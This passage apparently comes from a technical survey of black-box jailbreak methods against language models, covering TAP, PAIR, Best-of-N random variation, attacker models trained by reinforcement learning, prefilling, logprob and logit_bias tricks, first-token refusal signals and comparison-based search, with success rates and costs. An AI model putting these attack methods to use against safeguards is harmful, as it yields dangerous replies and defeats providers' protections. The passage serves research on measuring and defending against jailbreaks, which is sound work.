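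It is unclear how much the feedback helps. Against Fable 5.1, a single rewrite did nearly as well as TAP. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step, before it had any replies to learn from. PAIR also found most of its jailbreaks with the first or second prompt of a conversation, and in very long conversations its success rate fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a small experiment with 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, three of the four jailbreaks came in the first round and only one came from adapting after a refusal. These results suggest that much of the attacks' success comes from the attacker model's initial ideas. TAP beat the single rewrite by a wide margin on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but it also had more attempts, so the gap can't be attributed to feedback alone.

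A more informative judge may help. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, used one that estimates the probability that a reply engages with the request and how specific the reply is, from 0 to 1. Their attack multiplies the two:

attack score = P(engages) × specificity

A reply that almost certainly engages but is vague might get 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a less certain but more concrete one gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The attack refines a prompt while its score is rising, and otherwise switches to a different approach. With ten queries per request, it succeeded 19% of the time against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model, compared with 15% for TAP and 2% for PAIR. Its success rate rose from 14% with 5 queries to 31% with 40, compared with 25% for TAP with 40.

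The formula still gives a plain refusal a score near zero, however close the prompt came to working. Instead of using a score, an attacker can also ask the target to compare two prompts. Results also depend on the attacker model. When Tan, Hsu and colleagues replaced Mixtral with Vicuna-13B as the attacker, TAP's success rate against a small Qwen model fell from 76% to 32%, and their own attack's rate fell from 86% to 78%. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attacker model.

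### Many tries with random changes

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, Best-of-N, that doesn't use the model's replies to choose what to try next. It randomly changes the spelling and capitalization of a request while keeping it readable, and sends up to *N* variations, stopping when a judge finds a harmful reply.

The attack works because a model that usually refuses a request may still comply with some variation of it. A model that complies with one variation in a thousand looks safe in a test with a single query, but has a 63% chance of complying at least once in a thousand independent tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful replies to 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when asked once without changes, 41% after 100 variations and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% after 10,000. Running 100 variations on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on 50% of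 requests. The researchers read every reply that the judge flagged, but counted a reply as harmful even if it gave only part of the information requested.

With 500 tries, randomly varying the text gave attack success rates 3.5 to 22 times higher than repeating the unchanged request. But even a variation that had worked once produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when the team sent it again.

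Hughes and colleagues fitted the growth of the ASR with a power law:

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) falls from 0.89 at 100 tries to 0.25 at 10,000, a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in tries. If this trend continued, 100,000 tries would give an ASR of about 88%. The team tested this kind of forecast by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the ASR at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and tended to be too low where the final ASR was high.

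The average success rate grows gradually because some requests are easy and others are hard. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For three requests with *p* equal to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the average chance of success is 25% after 10 tries, 58% after 100 and 88% after 1,000. The first request usually succeeds early, so the later gains come from the two harder ones.

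*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the ASR follows a clean power law. Another group had reported exponential growth at large *N*, which the paper attributes to the limited number of requests in the datasets. In the three-request example, once the two easier requests have been broken, the rest of the curve depends on a single value of *p*. The fitted curve may still be good enough to forecast one order of magnitude ahead, but it only weakly supports the idea that every request will eventually break.

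More tries help only if they are different. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that *N* draws are separate attempts only if the prompt varies or the target or its defence behaves randomly. Sending a fixed prompt to a deterministic model a thousand times counts as one attempt. The paper suggests dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by *N*. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

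Best-of-N needs many tries on hard requests. A request with a *p* of 0.0001 takes about 7,000 for an even chance of success. A large *N* also makes it more likely that the judge will raise a false alarm, which ends the attack early. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand replies. Hughes and colleagues saw the ASR level off for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 partly because false alarms had ended some runs. Combining methods can reduce the number of tries. When they added a long list of examples of compliance to the prompt, the attack needed 274 variations to reach an ASR of 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, down from about 6,000.

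### Attacker models trained on a judge's ratings

PAIR's attacker model starts from scratch with each request. Other researchers train an attacker model with reinforcement learning, using the judge's rating as a reward so that the model becomes more likely to write prompts that work. Training takes many queries, but afterwards the model can write a prompt for a new request directly. This kind of attack is suited to finding weaknesses that recur across many requests.

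*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) describes training an attacker model in three stages. The model first learns to imitate existing jailbreaks. It then earns rewards for prompts that differ from one another but still match the original request, because a model rewarded only for success can settle on one trick and repeat it. The last stage gradually introduces rewards for successful jailbreaks.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also rewards variety. It trains an attacker model on 5,000 examples, each with its own criteria for the automatic ratings used as rewards. It then uses OpenAI's moderation service to measure success on 654 other examples. Using a different judge for the test is sensible, because the attacker model may learn to exploit the mistakes of the judge used in training.

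Stock refusals also hinder reinforcement learning, because the attacker model learns nothing about finding jailbreaks if every attempt gets the same rating. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the model learns from batches of 64, only about one batch in 16 contains a success. *Auto-RT* (2025) describes how training then drifts towards the other parts of the reward, such as variety, and away from finding jailbreaks. To give the attacker model partial credit, it fine-tunes a copy of the target on toxic data, which weakens the copy's refusals, and rewards prompts that work on that copy. Someone who sees only the target's text can't make this copy. They would have to weaken a different open model and hope that the results transfer.

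The attacker model may itself refuse to help. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), the attacker was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that often refused to write jailbreaks. In 40 of the 48 training runs that focused on a single harmful behaviour, it never stopped refusing, and the resulting attackers had a success rate of zero with one attempt per request. It did stop in every run that trained on several behaviours together, and those attackers succeeded at least 50% of the time. Easier behaviours may have supplied early rewards that the single-behaviour runs lacked. Because the 40 zero success rates came from the attacker's refusals, they are not evidence about the target's.

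### Fixing the start of the reply

Gradient-based and score-based attacks use thousands of evaluations to make a target opening more likely. Prefilling supplies the opening in one step, because the service lets the caller write the start of the reply and the model continues from it. The opening is then certain, so success depends only on whether the model goes on to give a harmful answer. Prefilling exposes the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues had found in open models.

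Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, tested prefilling on 520 requests from AdvBench, without the template that Andriushchenko's team had used. One version used the same fixed opening throughout. In the other, an attacker model revised the opening after reading each reply, much as PAIR revises a prompt. A language model judged the results:

| Model | Fixed opening | Revised opening |
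|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5% | 85.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 12.2% |

The 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far below the 100% in the earlier study. The two studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, but the template probably accounts for a good part of the gap. When Li and colleagues combined revised openings with an attack that rewrites the request, that attack's ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 37.7% to 76.9%. A compliant opening that rarely works alone can therefore still make another attack much stronger. They also noticed that Claude's replies to revised openings often broke off after a few words, and suspected that a separate detector was stopping them.

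The main limit on prefilling now is whether the service accepts it. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended the technique for controlling the format of replies. Anthropic has since removed prefilling from newer models. Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it, whether customers reach them through Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from Agno, which makes software for AI agents. Anthropic's *Migration guide* confirms that prefilled requests to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 return an error.

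OpenAI had already stopped supporting prefilling after GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to Li and colleagues. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 accepted it in the group's 2025 tests, but the two companies' current services may not. No provider can block prefilling for someone running published weights, because that person controls the text the model continues from. For instance, anyone running DeepSeek V4 Pro on their own machine can prefill its responses, whatever DeepSeek's service permits.

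### People working by trial and error

ChatGPT users wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, and people still do some of the work in automated attacks. A person reading a refusal can notice what the model objected to, guess why, and try something unrelated. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe two weaknesses that an earlier analysis found behind many hand-written jailbreaks. The first is a conflict between the model's training to be capable and helpful and its training to be safe. The second is that the model can handle some kinds of input, such as encoded text, that its safety training never covered.

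Andriushchenko's team wrote the rules in their template one at a time, testing them on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The finished template had a 0% success rate on GPT-4o, and adding random search, an automated attack that uses the model's scores, barely helped. The team made progress only by customizing the template for GPT-4o by hand.

Published attack templates understate what human attackers can do. Chao and colleagues tested ten of the most successful templates from a public collection and found average success rates of 56% on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2 and the two Claude models. In Franco's tests, fixed disguises such as encodings and stock role-play framings succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, in about 47,000 attempts on each. Developers can train models on published tricks or filter for them. A person who is free to invent new ones is a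 much harder test, as Nasr and colleagues' experiments with human participants showed.

Writing attacks by hand takes skilled people's time, which is hard to express as a query budget. A failed attack is also hard to interpret, since someone else might have thought of an approach that worked.

The query budgets in this table are typical of the studies above. Each budget is the number of calls to the target per request, unless otherwise noted.

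| Family | Signal that replaces the score | Typical query budget | Weakness revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Scores or weights of another model | One to a few; the search runs elsewhere | Flaws that models share |
| Attacker model that rewrites | Reply text and a judge's rating | 10 to about 100 | Refusals that depend on framing |
| Best-of-N | None, except the judge's signal to stop | 100 to 10,000 | A small but real chance of complying |
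| Trained attacker model | A judge's ratings during training | Many in training, then few | Patterns that work across requests |
| Prefilling | None needed with a fixed opening | 1 to 100 | Safety training concentrated in the first tokens |
| People | Their own reading of the reply | No fixed number | Gaps that automated attacks don't look for |

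## How much protection does hiding the scores give?

When a provider hides its model's scores, attackers lose the number that guides random search and the proxy attacks. With enough queries, though, they can still measure how often the model complies. The protection therefore depends on how many queries it takes to replace one logprob, and on whether attackers can find another signal that requires fewer queries.

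### Which services still return scores

In 2025, model scores (logprobs) were fairly easy to get. In *JULI*, Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025) obtained logprobs for the five most likely tokens at each position from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and noted that services usually return no more than 20. By late 2026, availability was less consistent. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support logprobs. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, doesn't mention logprobs.

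| Model | Scores available to a caller |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently available with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not stated at release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top five tokens per position, in 2025 tests |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None, according to one user |
| Claude models | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and other open-weight models | All of them, on one's own machine |

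OpenAI's restrictions on scores are linked to reasoning. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message that rejects logprob requests because the model reasons. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI may therefore have technical reasons for hiding the scores, and any protection against jailbreaks may be a side effect. Availability can also change without notice. One tester eventually got 20 alternatives per position from GPT-5.4, although another user's request for two had failed. GPT-5.4 mini still returned an error.

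Hiding the scores also prevents a leak that doesn't depend on searching for prompts. The list of likely next tokens can contain parts of an answer that the model declines to give. Across several models, Wang and colleagues found more than 85% of the tokens of harmful answers among the top five candidates. Many of those tokens must be ordinary words that fit almost any sentence, so the figure overstates how much dangerous knowledge the lists contain. Still, the team used such lists to recover harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model rated these answers 4.19 out of 5 for harmfulness on average, compared with 2.52 for an attack that only disguised the prompt.

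### How a change to logit_bias stopped two attacks

A provider can also keep returning scores but limit what an attacker can work out from them. OpenAI did this in March 2024, which disabled the attacks that Sitawarin's and Hayase's teams had run against its models.

Both attacks needed the logprob of every token in a chosen target text. OpenAI returned logprobs only for the few most likely tokens at each position, and a compliant token is often missing from that list while the model is still refusing. The teams got round this with logit_bias, a setting that adds a number to a chosen token's logit. If a token has probability *p* and the caller adds *b* to its logit, its probability becomes

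*q* = *p* × *e*^*b* / (1 − *p* + *p* × *e*^*b*)

A large enough *b* pushes the token onto the list. The attacker then reads *q* and solves for the original probability:

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *e*^*b* × (1 − *q*))

If a token has a probability of 0.69 with a bias of 10, its probability without the bias is about 0.0001. After March 2024, a bias still changed which tokens the model produced but no longer changed the logprobs that came back. A bias could therefore no longer bring a token into the returned list, and attackers could no longer get the probabilities they needed.

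Restricting the scores stopped the attacks that depended on the missing detail, but random search on logprobs, a simpler attack, still worked. It needs the score of only one token, though that token has to be on the list. Researchers were still running it against GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini in 2025.

### What it costs to estimate a score by sampling

An attacker without access to scores can still estimate the probability of a harmful reply by repeating a prompt, but this is slow when harmful replies are rare. If each independent try has a 0.001 probability of producing one, the attacker needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

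Seeing one success says little about whether a change to the prompt has helped. To guide a search, the attacker has to tell two prompts apart, and the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of samples that each prompt needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, *n* is about 23,500. The number depends heavily on how rare success is and how big the improvement is:

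| Probabilities to tell apart | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.03 and 0.45 | about 12 |
| 0.03 and 0.09 | about 240 |
| 0.001 and 0.002 | about 23,500 |
| 0.001 and 0.0011 | about 1.6 million |

The values 0.03 and 0.09 come from the first step of the earlier random-search example, where one query with scores was enough to see the improvement.

Sampling is also expensive. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol. With a 200-token prompt and 100 tokens of reasoning and reply, 23,500 samples cost about $33. A search that tried 1,000 changes, with that many samples for each, would cost about $33,000 for one harmful request. Reasoning makes sampling more expensive because the attacker pays for all the hidden tokens that come before the first visible one.

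These calculations overstate how much protection hiding the scores gives, because most attackers don't need to compare prompts this precisely. Someone who draws 23,500 samples from a prompt that works once in a thousand tries will get about 23 harmful replies, and could have stopped at the first, as Best-of-N does. Precise estimates matter mainly to someone who wants a prompt that works reliably.

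Hiding the scores gives more protection when a compliant token starts with a tiny probability. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the token's logprob from −20 to −15, or from about two in a billion to three in ten million. A score-based search can detect the improvement and keep the change, provided the token is among those whose scores are returned. An attacker who sees only text will get refusals either way. This helps explain why text-only attacks so often begin with a good template, which can raise the probability enough for compliant responses to appear in samples.

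### A bound in bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to measure every kind of disclosure on one scale. They call everything the attacker sees in one reply *Z*, and the property the attacker wants to know *T*. For a jailbreak, *T* is a yes-or-no label for whether the attack succeeds. The leak per query is the mutual information between the two:

*I* = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *Z*)

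Here *H*(*T*) is the entropy of *T*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and *H*(*T* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty left after seeing the reply. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a reply that reveals how it landed leaks that whole bit. Kaneko and Baldwin claim that an attacker who accepts an error probability of ε needs at least this many queries:

*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*

With ε at 0.001, the numerator is about 10. An attacker would need about 1,000 queries if each leaked 0.01 bits, and about 100 if each leaked 0.1 bits.

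They tested this relation on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried jailbreaks, extracting hidden system prompts, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget, but used GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for jailbreaks. Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with visible reasoning.

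On a logarithmic plot of the number of queries, *N*, against the leak per query, *I*, the formula predicts a slope of −1. Attacks adapted from GCG and PAIR, which used the feedback, had slopes between −0.97 and −1.03. An attack that repeatedly paraphrased the request had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, which makes sense because paraphrasing ignores the extra signals. Reducing the randomness of the models' replies lowered the leak and raised the number of queries.

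The difference between a thousand queries and a hundred is good evidence that scores help these attacks, but the exact ratio is less certain. Kaneko and Baldwin stopped every attack at 2,000 queries, so they couldn't measure how many the hardest cases need. They counted a jailbreak as successful whenever OpenAI's moderation service flagged the reply, but a flagged reply may not have fulfilled the request. The text-only version of GCG needed more queries partly because it estimated likelihoods by sampling, for the reason calculated above. GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models wrote their displayed reasoning step by step on request, and this text may reveal different things from the hidden reasoning of current models.

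### Where the proof fails

The formula itself has a simple counterexample. Suppose *T* is a fair yes-or-no label and each reply states it correctly. The leak is one bit, and the attacker knows the answer for certain after one query, but the formula requires ten at ε = 0.001.

The mistake comes near the end of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, a standard result about how much information a reliable guess requires. Since *N* queries supply at most *N* × *I* bits, it gives

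*N* × *I* ≥ *H*(*T*) − *h*(ε)

where *h*(ε) is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability ε. The proof then observes that *h*(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε), and concludes that *N* × *I* must be at least log₂(1/ε). This doesn't follow. The inequality subtracts *h*(ε), so an upper limit on that term can't turn it into a larger requirement. For the fair label, *h*(0.001) is about 0.011, and the correct requirement is 0.989 bits, which one query satisfies.

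A separate argument in the paper does better for targets with many possible values. If *T* is equally likely to be any of *K* strings, then

*N* × *I* ≥ (1 − ε) × log₂ *K* − 1

At ε = 0.001, the right-hand side exceeds log₂(1/ε) once *K* passes about 2,000. There are far more possible system prompts than that, so under these assumptions the bound can hold for extracting a hidden prompt, but it doesn't hold for a yes-or-no label.

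When each reply leaks very little information, the number of queries an attacker needs can still be inversely proportional to the leak, as Kaneko and Baldwin say. Suppose each reply points to the correct label 55% of the time, independently of the others, and so leaks 0.0072 bits. An attacker who tallies the replies and stops when one label leads by 35 votes will be wrong less than once in a thousand times and will need about 350 replies on average. If the replies are right only 52.5% of the time, each leaks a quarter as much. The attacker then needs a lead of 70 votes for the same error rate, which takes about 1,400 replies on average, four times as many.

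The number of queries the tally needs also grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, because each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds of being right by the same factor. But the formula's constant is too large: in the 55% case, the formula requires about 1,380 queries, while the tally needs 350. Kaneko and Baldwin use a test of this type to argue that an attacker can reach their bound, but in this example the test needs far fewer queries than the bound.

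### Guessing a label and finding a jailbreak

Even a correct bound on guessing labels might have little relevance to jailbreaks. In the proof, ε is the chance of guessing a hidden label wrongly, whereas *N* in the experiments is the number of queries until an attack works. An attacker who can read a reply usually knows whether it is harmful, so they have little need to guess the labels of prompts they have already tried and instead need to find a prompt that works.

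The label has the same entropy, 0.081 bits, for a prompt that succeeds on 1% of tries as for one that succeeds on 99%, so replies that reveal it leak the same amount of information. At ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 123 queries for either prompt. But an attacker who wants a 99.9% chance of at least one success needs 688 tries with the weaker prompt and two with the stronger one.

A bound on the number of queries needed to find a jailbreak would have to account for how rare working prompts are and how much a reply to one prompt reveals about untried ones. A refusal can show for certain that a prompt failed and still give no hint about how to change it. Kaneko and Baldwin's measurements remain useful as results for particular attacks on seven models, but a provider couldn't safely use the formula to set a query limit.

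### What the first token gives away

Refusals may offer a more practical signal because they begin predictably. *Steering Away from Refusal* (Fu, Su and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2026) compared three open models' probability distributions for the first token of their replies. For each model, it measured how similar these distributions were across harmful requests and, separately, across harmless ones, on a scale from 0.5 for the most varied to 1 for identical.

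| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.975 | 0.566 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.914 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.741 | 0.521 |

Harmless requests call for many kinds of answers, so some of the difference is unrelated to safety training. Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three models, also refuses less uniformly than the other two. Still, the score for Llama-3-8B is close to the maximum, which means it begins its answers to very different harmful requests in nearly the same way.

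This gives an attacker something to measure. Fu and colleagues average the first-token distributions over many refused requests, then look for prompts whose distribution is as far as possible from that average. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = Σ *P*(token) × log[*P*(token) / *R*(token)]

where *P* is the distribution for the new prompt, *R* is the average for refusals, and the sum runs over all tokens. The attacker doesn't have to choose a target opening. On the other hand, moving away from a refusal isn't the same as moving towards a harmful answer, and the paper acknowledges that a prompt with a large distance may just produce something irrelevant.

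When a service returns logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens, the attack treats the remaining tokens as having negligible probability. When it returns none, the attack samples the first token repeatedly to estimate the probabilities. About a dozen samples per prompt can distinguish a refusal probability of 0.97 from one of 0.55, but distinguishing 0.999 from 0.998 takes 23,500. Fu and colleagues list the cost of sampling as their method's main limitation.

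The attack still worked without access to scores. On AdvBench, it succeeded 97.3% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 86.5% against GPT-4.1 nano. Against the Claude models, where it had to rely on sampling, it succeeded 94.0% of the time on Claude 3 Haiku and 63.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best of the four other attacks in the comparison reached 33.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

But most of that success came from jailbreak templates. The team tested the parts of the attack separately on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection:

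| Model | Optimized suffix alone | Selected template alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8% | 60% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 15% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 81% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 74% | 91% |

The suffix search added between 9 and 32 percentage points to a good template's success rate and achieved little alone. The distributions also informed the choice of templates, so these figures don't measure everything the distributions contributed. But an attacker who already had the templates could achieve most of the same success without reading any scores during the attack.

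A safeguard classifier made a bigger difference. When Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, checked the replies, the full attack's success rate fell from 95% to 36% on Llama-3-8B and from 82% to 51% on GPT-4.1 nano.

### Asking the target to compare two prompts

The easiest substitute for a score may be to have the target model compare prompts itself. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) built an attack that starts with a prompt and a suffix, changes part of the suffix at random, and asks the target which version is more likely to get a particular kind of response. If the target picks the new version, the attack keeps it. This is the same procedure as random search on logprobs, but it uses the target's comparison instead of the logprobs.

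Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't work. Zhang and colleagues checked this with an open vision model whose true scores they could read. They gradually altered an image and asked the model how confident it was about what the image showed. Its answer was nearly always 0, 5 or 95, too coarse to reveal a small improvement. The model was much more accurate when it compared two images. It sometimes preferred the worse image, but only when the true scores were close. More often it overlooked an improvement, which slows the search but doesn't misdirect it. The check used images, so models may not be equally good at comparing jailbreak prompts.

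For jailbreaks, the team used 50 AdvBench requests and a budget of 200 queries, with Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini as judges. A dash means that the model exposes no logprobs:

| Model | Before the search | Search with logprobs | Search with comparisons | Average queries with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
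| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | – | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | – | 40% | 79.3 |

The result for GPT-4.1 mini is the most surprising, because the attack with less access did much better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing directly for a compliant opening triggers the model's defences, while a question about two prompts seems harmless. The logprob search may also have been too short. Andriushchenko's team allowed up to 10,000 steps, so if the limit of 200 applied here too, the search might be able to do much better than 56%.

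Some of the attack's gain might also come from trying several variations, as in Best-of-N, rather than from comparing them, because the search is so short. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the attack needed fewer than five queries on average, and it already worked on 28% of requests before the search. A run that accepted changes at random would show how much the comparisons add, but Zhang and colleagues report no such run for jailbreaks.

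Success also depended on the starting point. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues started from templates that Andriushchenko's team had adapted to particular models. When they started from a random suffix instead, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78%, and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9. On Llama-3.1-70B, the rate stayed at 100% and the number of queries barely changed. A template with a transferred suffix had already broken Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 96% of requests in 2024, so the 100% result is less of an advance than it seems. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the comparison attack on 60% of requests, though the attack might have succeeded on some of those with a larger budget.

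Hiding the scores gave much more protection when the attacker was altering images so that a model would fail to recognize what they showed. Against the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the attack succeeded 82.5% of the time with logprobs and 47.4% with comparisons. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.7% and 50.8%. The results for prompt injections were closer to those for jailbreaks, and hiding the scores gave hardly any protection. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time with logprobs and 75.0% with comparisons.

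The attack fails when the target gives no usable answer. In the jailbreak tests, GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare the prompts, although it made comparisons in the other two kinds of test. The smallest Qwen model always chose the first image, even after the researchers swapped the order.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, with success on images rising from 5.3% to 21.0% and 47.4% as the models get larger. But the two Llama vision models differ by only 1.8 percentage points, which is one image out of 57, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks far better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. A more capable model may compare prompts better but also refuse more reliably, so it could be either easier or harder to attack.

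The team proposes three defences but doesn't test them. Developers could train models to refuse comparisons that would help an attacker, much as GPT-4o mini already did. Providers could restrict what models say about their own confidence when a question concerns security. They could also watch for long runs of similar queries. All three could hinder legitimate users, such as researchers who ask a model to assess prompts for safety testing.

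Monitoring should easily detect an attacker who estimates probabilities by sampling, since they may send the same prompt thousands of times. But the comparison attack needed about 80 queries on average against Claude Sonnet 4 and five against GPT-4.1 mini, so a detector that waits for a long run of similar prompts could miss it.

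## Why can a model resist gradient attacks and still fail against text-only ones?

An attacker with a model's weights can do everything a text-only attacker can, yet in published tests gradient-based attacks often do worse. This can happen because a test measures only the attack that someone ran, which may be far from the best one. Researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers, which label pictures, years before they began attacking chat models.

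### Masked gradients in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input, here a picture, with small changes that make the classifier choose the wrong label. An attacker with the weights computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves the pixels slightly in the direction that makes the correct label less likely, and repeats. By 2018, researchers had proposed many defences that seemed to stop such attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples still existed but the gradients no longer led to them. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

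The gradients failed for different reasons. Some defences contained a step without a usable gradient. Others changed the picture at random, so the gradient from one run was unreliable for the next. Others used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control.

Thermometer encoding is an example of a step without a usable slope. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.68 both become six ones and four zeros. A small change usually leaves the code the same, so the slope is zero, but the code jumps when the brightness passes 0.7. The designers combined this encoding with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked pictures. They reported that the classifier still labelled 80% of pictures correctly under a gradient-based attack they had built for the encoding.

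But they had also tried a transfer attack, using adversarial examples made on a model without the encoding, and it cut accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign of masking, because the attack with less information had done better. They ran the classifier normally but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier weaker.

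The team lists five signs that an attack has failed because of masked gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without gradients works better than one with them.
- The attack fails on some pictures even when it may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

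These signs don't catch every case, as the team acknowledges.

### Attacks that see only the label

Masking a model's gradients doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't use them. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label the classifier picks. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original picture. Each step is partly random, and the attack keeps a step only if the label is still wrong. The final picture looks almost identical to the original but gets the wrong label.

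Defensive distillation cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. During training, this defence divides the logits by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying the softmax. After training, it stops dividing them. Suppose *T* is 20, there are only two labels, and the logit of the correct label is 40 higher than that of the wrong one. During training, the division reduces this difference to 2, so the wrong label has a probability of 0.12. After training, the difference is the full 40, and the probability is about 4 × 10^−18. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is minus that probability, so a computer will usually round it to zero, which leaves the attacker with no gradient to follow.

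The defence had barely changed which pictures fooled the network. On a set of handwritten digits, the Boundary Attack needed changes that were 17% larger than without the defence, measured by the squared difference between pictures. On a set of small photos, the changes were 2.3 times as large but still tiny. A simple gradient-based attack failed on both sets. But when other researchers computed the loss from the logits instead of the probabilities, the success rate of gradient-based attacks returned to almost 100%. Whether gradients are masked therefore depends on the attacker's choice of loss as well as on the model.

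Attacking a classifier without gradients took many queries. On one large network, the Boundary Attack ran the classifier about 1.2 million times per picture, while a strong gradient-based attack took 16,000 runs and 16,000 gradient calculations. Finding a change that people wouldn't notice took far fewer queries than finding the smallest possible change. Later attacks also needed fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions of change by trying both at the same size, without measuring exactly how far each must go to alter the label. If only one fools the classifier, that direction is better.

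### Telling the explanations apart in a language model

Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on image models usually have the same goal and the same limit on how much they may change the image, so a better result without gradients suggests a problem with the gradients. On language models, a gradient-based jailbreak and a text-only one often differ in their loss, prompt format and budget, and any of these could explain why one succeeds and the other fails. If a gradient attack fails on a language model that other attacks can break, the main possible causes are masked gradients, a weak search, and a loss that doesn't track harm.

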